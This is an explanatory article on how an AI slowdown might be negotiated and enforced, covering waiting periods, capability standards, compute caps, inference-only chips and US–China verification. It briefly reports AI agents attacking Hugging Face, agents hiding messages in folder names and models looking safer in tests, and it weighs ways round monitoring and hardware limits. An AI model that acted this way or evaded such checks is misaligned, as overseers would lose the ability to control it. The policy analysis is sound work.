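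Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American in June that he doubted Anthropic wanted to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Four months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to pause. It later raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, so investors would have been a natural audience for its claims about responsibility.

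METR, an outside group that Anthropic invited in, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which does not fit the idea that progress was stalling.

Amodei has also asked for laws that a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to want. He would let states go further than a federal law in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they had complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points. Amodei also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without better safeguards. That would restrict the leading companies first and give others a chance to catch up.

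Other parts of his programme do favour Anthropic. Export controls weaken Chinese competitors, and a large company can pay for audits more easily than a start-up. Mowshowitz also complains that the leading companies have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. People who suspect the companies' motives can judge each rule by whom it would restrain. A limit on the most capable models is harder to explain as self-protection than a costly licence for every developer.

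### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. He said the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he also blamed the growing opposition to AI on "very negative forces". Since he treats AI as a contest with one winner, an offer to slow down together has little appeal for him.

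Amodei wants cooperation with China, but in his essay he also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reported the Chinese response. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. A senior Chinese security official had already accused certain countries, meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

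China's leaders warn about the dangers of AI, so they object mainly to the terms of a slowdown. Suppose a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead, giving the United States an expected 75 of the 100 in the earlier example and China only 25. Even if the Chinese put the danger at 50 per cent, they would refuse, because they could expect 40 by racing alone. Export controls make the offer look like a trap, but they also reduce what China could gain by refusing. If a chip shortage meant China could win only 40 of the 100 by racing alone, its expected gain would fall to 20, and it would do better to accept 25. Amodei's combination of talks and controls could therefore work, provided the Chinese share his view of the danger and believe the Americans would really slow down.

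The two governments took a much smaller step when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, setting up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, neither of which mentions slowing down. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

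US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they were to continue the dialogue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

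The planned US-China channel for AI incidents will work only if each government learns of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in the same article, thought the September summit may have achieved almost as much as relations between the countries allow. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

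Warnings could still affect the race by changing what each side believes. If Chinese and American officials learned of several serious incidents in each other's countries, both might decide that the race itself is too dangerous. Each would then need a way to tell whether the other had stopped, which a channel for reporting accidents does not provide.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

A leader can hold back without being overtaken for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. He has reasons to describe the race as close, since a narrow lead makes his six-week delay look more generous and strengthens the case for export controls. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger, especially if judged by whether China could advance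 the frontier by itself. But the Korea Times noted that Chinese models already match American ones on some measures.

If a leader with a lead of L months slows to a fraction f of its normal speed while its follower continues at full speed, the follower draws level after

months until level = L ÷ (1 − f)

If the leading developer slows down, its followers may slow down too, because they learn from it. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from leading models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Suppose a third of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and that this part ends when the leader stops. The follower would then close the gap at two thirds of its usual speed.

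| Lead | Leader stops | Leader works at half speed | Leader stops and the follower has less to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, between American companies | 3 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months, over China | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 12 months, over China | 12 months | 24 months | 18 months |

If the leader works at half speed for 12 months, it ends up six months behind its own schedule, the same delay as if it had stopped for six months.

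Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, and it would use up half of a three-month lead if everything Anthropic does later also slipped by six weeks. But if the real delay is only two or three days, as Lifland's group estimates, Anthropic gave up about 3 per cent of that lead. In that case, it could delay longer without losing its lead, and the current delay gains very little time for safety work.

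A leader would also want to keep some of its lead in reserve, since it cannot be sure how far behind its rivals are. Theft of its best model's weights could end the lead at once, so the security work Anthropic is doing during its delay also protects the time the United States could use for a longer delay.

On these figures, one American company alone can stop for weeks, or perhaps a few months, before a domestic rival overtakes it. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could delay by about six to twelve months, minus any part of their lead they kept in reserve. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work. A year would use up even the longest lead he describes, and two years would require either a much larger American lead than he thinks exists or a slowdown in China as well.

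## How an AI slowdown could be enforced

A slowdown of one or two years would need rules that bind rival companies and eventually rival countries. Each would want proof that the others were obeying. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, which is harder to measure. The main proposals differ in whether they try to limit computing hardware or what models can do.

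| Design | What it limits | Who checks | Likely ways round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next | The developer now, an agency under a law | Unfinished models, research relabelled as safety work | Days or weeks of research per model |
| Safety standards | Training or release above set capabilities | Government testers, auditors, evaluators inside companies | Models that look weaker or safer in tests | Delays, staff time, exposure of trade secrets |
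| Compute cap | Operations used in a training run | A regulator or treaty body that tracks chips | Better algorithms, hidden training runs | Later arrival of more capable models |
| Inference-only chips | Supply of hardware that can train models | Inspectors at chip factories and data centres | Training chips that already exist | A redesigned chip industry, much less AI research |

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

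Amodei's essay of 30 November set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days and exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

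Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which operators push into a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away, as Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reported. The comparison is a good one, because the wait slows research most when the new model would have speeded it up most. If the new model would make research k times as fast, and the company has to keep using the old one for w days, then

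time lost = w × (1 − 1 ÷ k)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait would matter even more if models could build their successors without people. If each model took a week to build the next, a company could go through 52 generations in a year with no wait, about 17 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The wait would give people time to study each generation before it built the next.

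Outsiders would find the rule hard to check. A model that writes research code uses the same chips and electricity as one that answers customers, so inspectors couldn't tell the two apart by watching the building. An evaluator inside the company could read the logs of which model did which work. Even then, the company could get around the rule by using a model saved halfway through training, before the waiting period began. It could also describe a project as safety research when the results would help make the next model more capable.

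A waiting period in one country could increase the danger to the world. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. Making the leader wait before it uses new AI models for research lowers its own risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the total risk. The delay slows the leader late in the race, when AI is already very capable, and gives the follower a chance to catch up at that dangerous stage. Gan assumes an 18-month race with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so his result should be read as a warning about timing rather than a forecast.

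### Standards that tighten as models improve

Amodei's other principles would let a regulator stop a particular model. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Evaluators with access similar to that of employees would check the company's claims. If a model crossed certain capability thresholds without better safeguards, the law could block its training or use. Covering internal use matters because a rule about public release would not have reached the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still being tested.

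Altman and Brockman proposed something similar on the same day, but they also want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limit would apply even to an AI with exactly the aims its developers intended, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". It could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They asked every frontier lab to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. OpenAI gave no figure for the first threshold.

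It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which a developer can calculate while a model is still training. A company could see a limit approaching and stop in time, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model. But a company could end pretraining just short of the limit and then make the model more capable with reinforcement learning, which is one reason to use other evaluations as well. A regulator would also have to keep the test text secret, since a model trained on it would get a misleading score.

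To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models' behaviour reliably. One way to test this is to have agents misbehave on purpose and count how often the monitoring system notices. If it catches every case in n independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence

share of misbehaviour missed < 3 ÷ n

Showing that the system misses fewer than one case in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. Those trials would provide little evidence about whether it catches kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's agents, for example, left each other messages in folder names, which a test designer could easily have overlooked.

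Mowshowitz supports risk reports, outside testing and embedded evaluators but doubts they would stop anyone. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Embedded evaluators could notice such a difference if companies gave them full access.

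Standards like these fit the danger better than any rule about hardware, because they would block only dangerous models. But they also depend most on judgement. OpenAI admits that people would have to interpret them, so companies could dispute the interpretation whenever a model comes close to a threshold. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down is not enough. He responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

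### A ban by law and a cap by treaty

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, with Casar as co-sponsor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would permanently prohibit developing and deploying superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

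The bill is separate from Sanders's bill to halt data-centre construction. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* defines superintelligence by ability, not by training compute. A system counts if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much broader than the usual idea of an AI far more capable than people, and some would say the best models of 2026 already meet it. A regulator would also struggle to apply either test to a model before it is trained.

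A cap on training compute avoids that problem, since a regulator can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the time planned. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example in which the American government would ask companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ operations and would register all those above 10²⁵. The one-gigawatt campus in the earlier calculation would reach 10²⁷ in about a week. For a model trained on another model's answers, the total would include the compute used for both, which closes a loophole. The example also limits a running AI to 10²⁰ operations a second, because a developer could otherwise get more out of a permitted model by running it on far more chips.

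The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty around such a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how they are used. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a member of the institute's team said possible penalties for violators range from sanctions to destroying their infrastructure. Attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so the threat to do so would be much more believable against a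 small country than against China.

*AI Breakout Time* would set the limit differently, using a method from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Breakout time is how long a country would need to get from what it is allowed to have to what is forbidden. The Iran agreement aimed to keep the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb at about a year, so that other governments could respond. An AI treaty could likewise limit permitted models so that even a skilled team would need at least a year to get from them to a dangerous one. This addresses the real question of whether anyone could react in time, but somebody would have to estimate how fast a secret team could work.

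### How long a fixed cap would hold

A cap that never changes gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose a cap stays at the size of today's largest training run. A capability that would need M times as much compute with today's methods becomes possible under the cap after

years = ln M ÷ ln g

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. The table uses the earlier range of 3 to 6 times a year. For comparison, it also shows when developers would reach the same capability if there were no cap and training compute grew fivefold a year.

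| Compute needed with today's methods | Cap, efficiency 3× a year | No cap, 3× | Cap, efficiency 6× a year | No cap, 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 100 times the cap | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.0 years |

For a capability ten times beyond the cap, the delay is about 15 months at the lower rate of improvement and 7 months at the higher one. That would give Amodei much of the extra time he wants for alignment work, but it would not delay superintelligence by a generation. The delay would be longer if researchers found fewer improvements without large experiments, and shorter if the AI systems already in use could find improvements faster than people do.

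A cap on training compute would have to fall as fast as training efficiency rose to hold a capability back permanently. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after five years. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, the limit would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²³, and a rule that once affected a handful of companies would cover many more universities and businesses.

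### Why inspectors can follow the chips

Enforcing a cap is possible because advanced chips come from so few places. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and three companies make nearly all the memory used with them. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips or demand a record of every sale.

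William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that China has come closest to building the whole chip supply chain at home but still needs foreign parts. He also argued that chips already in use leave a long paper trail, because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to reduce their tax.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites evidence that smugglers have moved AI chips on a large scale to countries under American export controls. It suggests that chips could confirm their own location, which would let honest owners prove cheaply that they still have them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) studied checks that the United States could introduce in about a year, covering where chips are, who is using them and whether the use is forbidden. The same methods could later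 help monitor a treaty.

Finding out what a chip is doing is the hardest of these checks. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes, as a quick first step, that companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The rule is simple, but an inspector would need to know that chips supposedly answering customers were not secretly training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three methods, and its author would want at least one of them in place before trusting such a rule:

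- The data centre proves that declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of its computation or memory.
- Operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase the progress of a hidden training run.
- Inspectors recompute the chips' answers so precisely that less than 0.01 per cent of the output could carry hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Inspectors could also rely on insiders, since a hidden training run needs engineers and any of them might report it. The United Nations paper therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers.

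### Chips that run models but cannot train them

In October 2026, Fithian and more than two dozen other researchers, including the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed enforcing the limit through hardware. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, and owners would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Holliday described a pause of perhaps ten years, during which people could keep using existing models.

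Designers can make chips that run AI models but can't easily train them, by leaving out or restricting operations that only training needs. To answer a question, a chip passes the data through the model's weights once for each piece of text. To train the model, chips must also work backwards from each error, calculate how every weight should change, store the new weights and share the changes with thousands of other chips. The most extreme design builds the weights of one approved model permanently into the chip. Such chips exist but sell poorly because a better model soon makes them obsolete, a disadvantage that a pause would remove.

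Inference-only chips have to make training very inefficient, not just slower than on a normal chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that people could probably adapt some current inference chips for training easily. It estimates that suitable chips would take one to four years, so a government that wanted to pause next month would still have to supervise the chips already in use.

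Those existing chips are the largest gap in the plan. Fithian replies that cheating would take a very large number of them. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Anyone trying to advance the frontier would have to hide an enormous data centre, or convince the world for months that it was being used for something else.

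This reply is convincing at the start of a pause but weakens over time. Suppose a cheater wants to train a model with ten times the effective compute of GPT-6 Astra, which would take a million of today's chips for the same number of months. The table shows how many chips it would take later, both at the usual rate of efficiency gains and if the pause halved the speed of research.

| Years into the pause | Efficiency 3× a year | Efficiency 6× a year | 3× a year, research at half speed | 6× a year, research at half speed |
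|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 110,000 | 28,000 | 330,000 | 170,000 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 130 | 64,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 17 | Under 1 | 4,100 | 130 |

The last row shows that projecting recent trends for ten years is absurd, since nobody expects to train such a model on a single chip. But even much slower gains could make the number of chips needed small enough for a determined government to hide. *Is a pause enforceable?* describes a possible point at which enforcement breaks down because training runs have become too small for anyone to police. Supporters of the hardware plan accept this. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

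Reinforcement learning offers another way to evade limits on training hardware. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questioned whether very large training runs were still the best point for governments to control AI. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks are inference, and only the updates to its weights need training hardware. If attempts took nine tenths of the operations (an illustrative figure), a cheater could run those on permitted chips and would need hidden chips only for the rest. Ordinary inference chips would not prevent this, but chips that run only approved models would, because every update produces a new model that no one has approved.

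Fithian and his co-authors also admit that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Scientists would lose much of their freedom to train new models, though the plan allows for internationally run centres where they could use training chips openly. Businesses would keep all the AI they have now. This is the best answer to people who fear that a pause would wreck the economy, but it would not help patients waiting for treatments that only a more capable model could find.

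### Whether China and the United States would keep an agreement

The hardware plan assumes that both countries want to pause if they can be sure the other has. Gan models how long they would continue to want this. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has less to copy as the gap narrows. So if the follower broke an agreement on the first day, the leader would have up to a year to respond.

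But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, even though nobody uses it to train better models, so a country that cheats later has more chips to do it with. After two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months, and the leader would have to monitor it much more closely to be safe. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months.

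| Change in Gan's example | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both do safety research and can verify the other's | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American export controls limit China's compute and so make an agreement easier to police, although Chinese officials see them as a reason not to sign one.

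Gan took many of his numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, including how much each government values the agreement, so the exact dates mean little. His finding that unused compute gradually weakens an agreement is more reliable, and it favours stopping the production of training chips over capping training alone. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors who can see what a data centre is doing will learn military secrets. That risk may matter more to generals than money, and a government might refuse inspectors because of it even if it intended to comply.

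The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* casts doubt on whether anyone can verify how capable frontier models are, and proposes that governments control AI's most dangerous uses instead. That doubt is a fair objection to treaties that limit what models can do. It is a weaker objection to a limit on chips, because inspectors could notice a country building a new data centre full of training hardware without having to judge a model's abilities.

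### Public support and the new Congress

Most Americans say in polls that they would accept slower AI development. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Supporters of a pause see clear public backing in results like these, and *Is pausing AI possible?* takes this view.

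The surveys are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Neither included a question about whether people would accept delays to medical treatments or foreign inspectors in American data centres, and both came before the incidents of 2026. People can also hold an opinion without voting on it. The surveys do show that a politician who supports a slowdown is unlikely to lose an election for that reason alone.

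The new Congress meets in January 2027 with Democrats in control of both houses. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill, since bills expire at the end of each Congress. Trump could veto it, and supporters would need many Republican votes to reach the two thirds of each house required to override him. The White House has preferred voluntary promises. Amodei welcomed the White House's accord with AI companies but argued that a single company could endanger the public by backing out.

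Export controls have a better chance because members of both parties support them. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that Amodei asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, which he said would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Members of Congress who reject any slowdown could vote for these bills to stay ahead of China. If the government then learned to track exported chips, it would have part of what it needed to enforce a cap later.

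The government can also act without a new law. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic said that rival systems had the same weakness that worried officials. The government can therefore stop a product quickly, but this may achieve little when the rule covers only one company.

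### Surveillance and the abuse of power

Every way of enforcing a slowdown gives somebody the power to decide which AI other people may build. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control the "kill switch". He also expects regulatory capture. A waiting period or a safety standard gives officials power over a few companies. Chips that run only approved models would give them much more, because whoever kept the list of approved models could remove one because of the political content of its answers, or approve a secret one for the army.

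Safeguards could limit this power. The rules could apply equally to every developer and to the armed forces, courts could review decisions, and several countries could share control, as in Buterin's plan for chips that need three signatures. Inspectors could check how much training a data centre was doing without reading its customers' conversations. But governments would find it hard to resist exempting their armed forces, and a rival country would be foolish to accept a pause that allowed this.

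Enforcement would intrude more on privacy as time passed. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected strongly to controls on what people can do with their own computers, and would accept them only for hardware too powerful to run at home, with a threshold that rose as home computers improved. Enforcement would need the threshold to fall. As algorithms became more efficient, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips or leave more of them unwatched. MIRI's treaty would restrict the research that makes algorithms more efficient to avoid this problem, but governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish as well as what machines they own.
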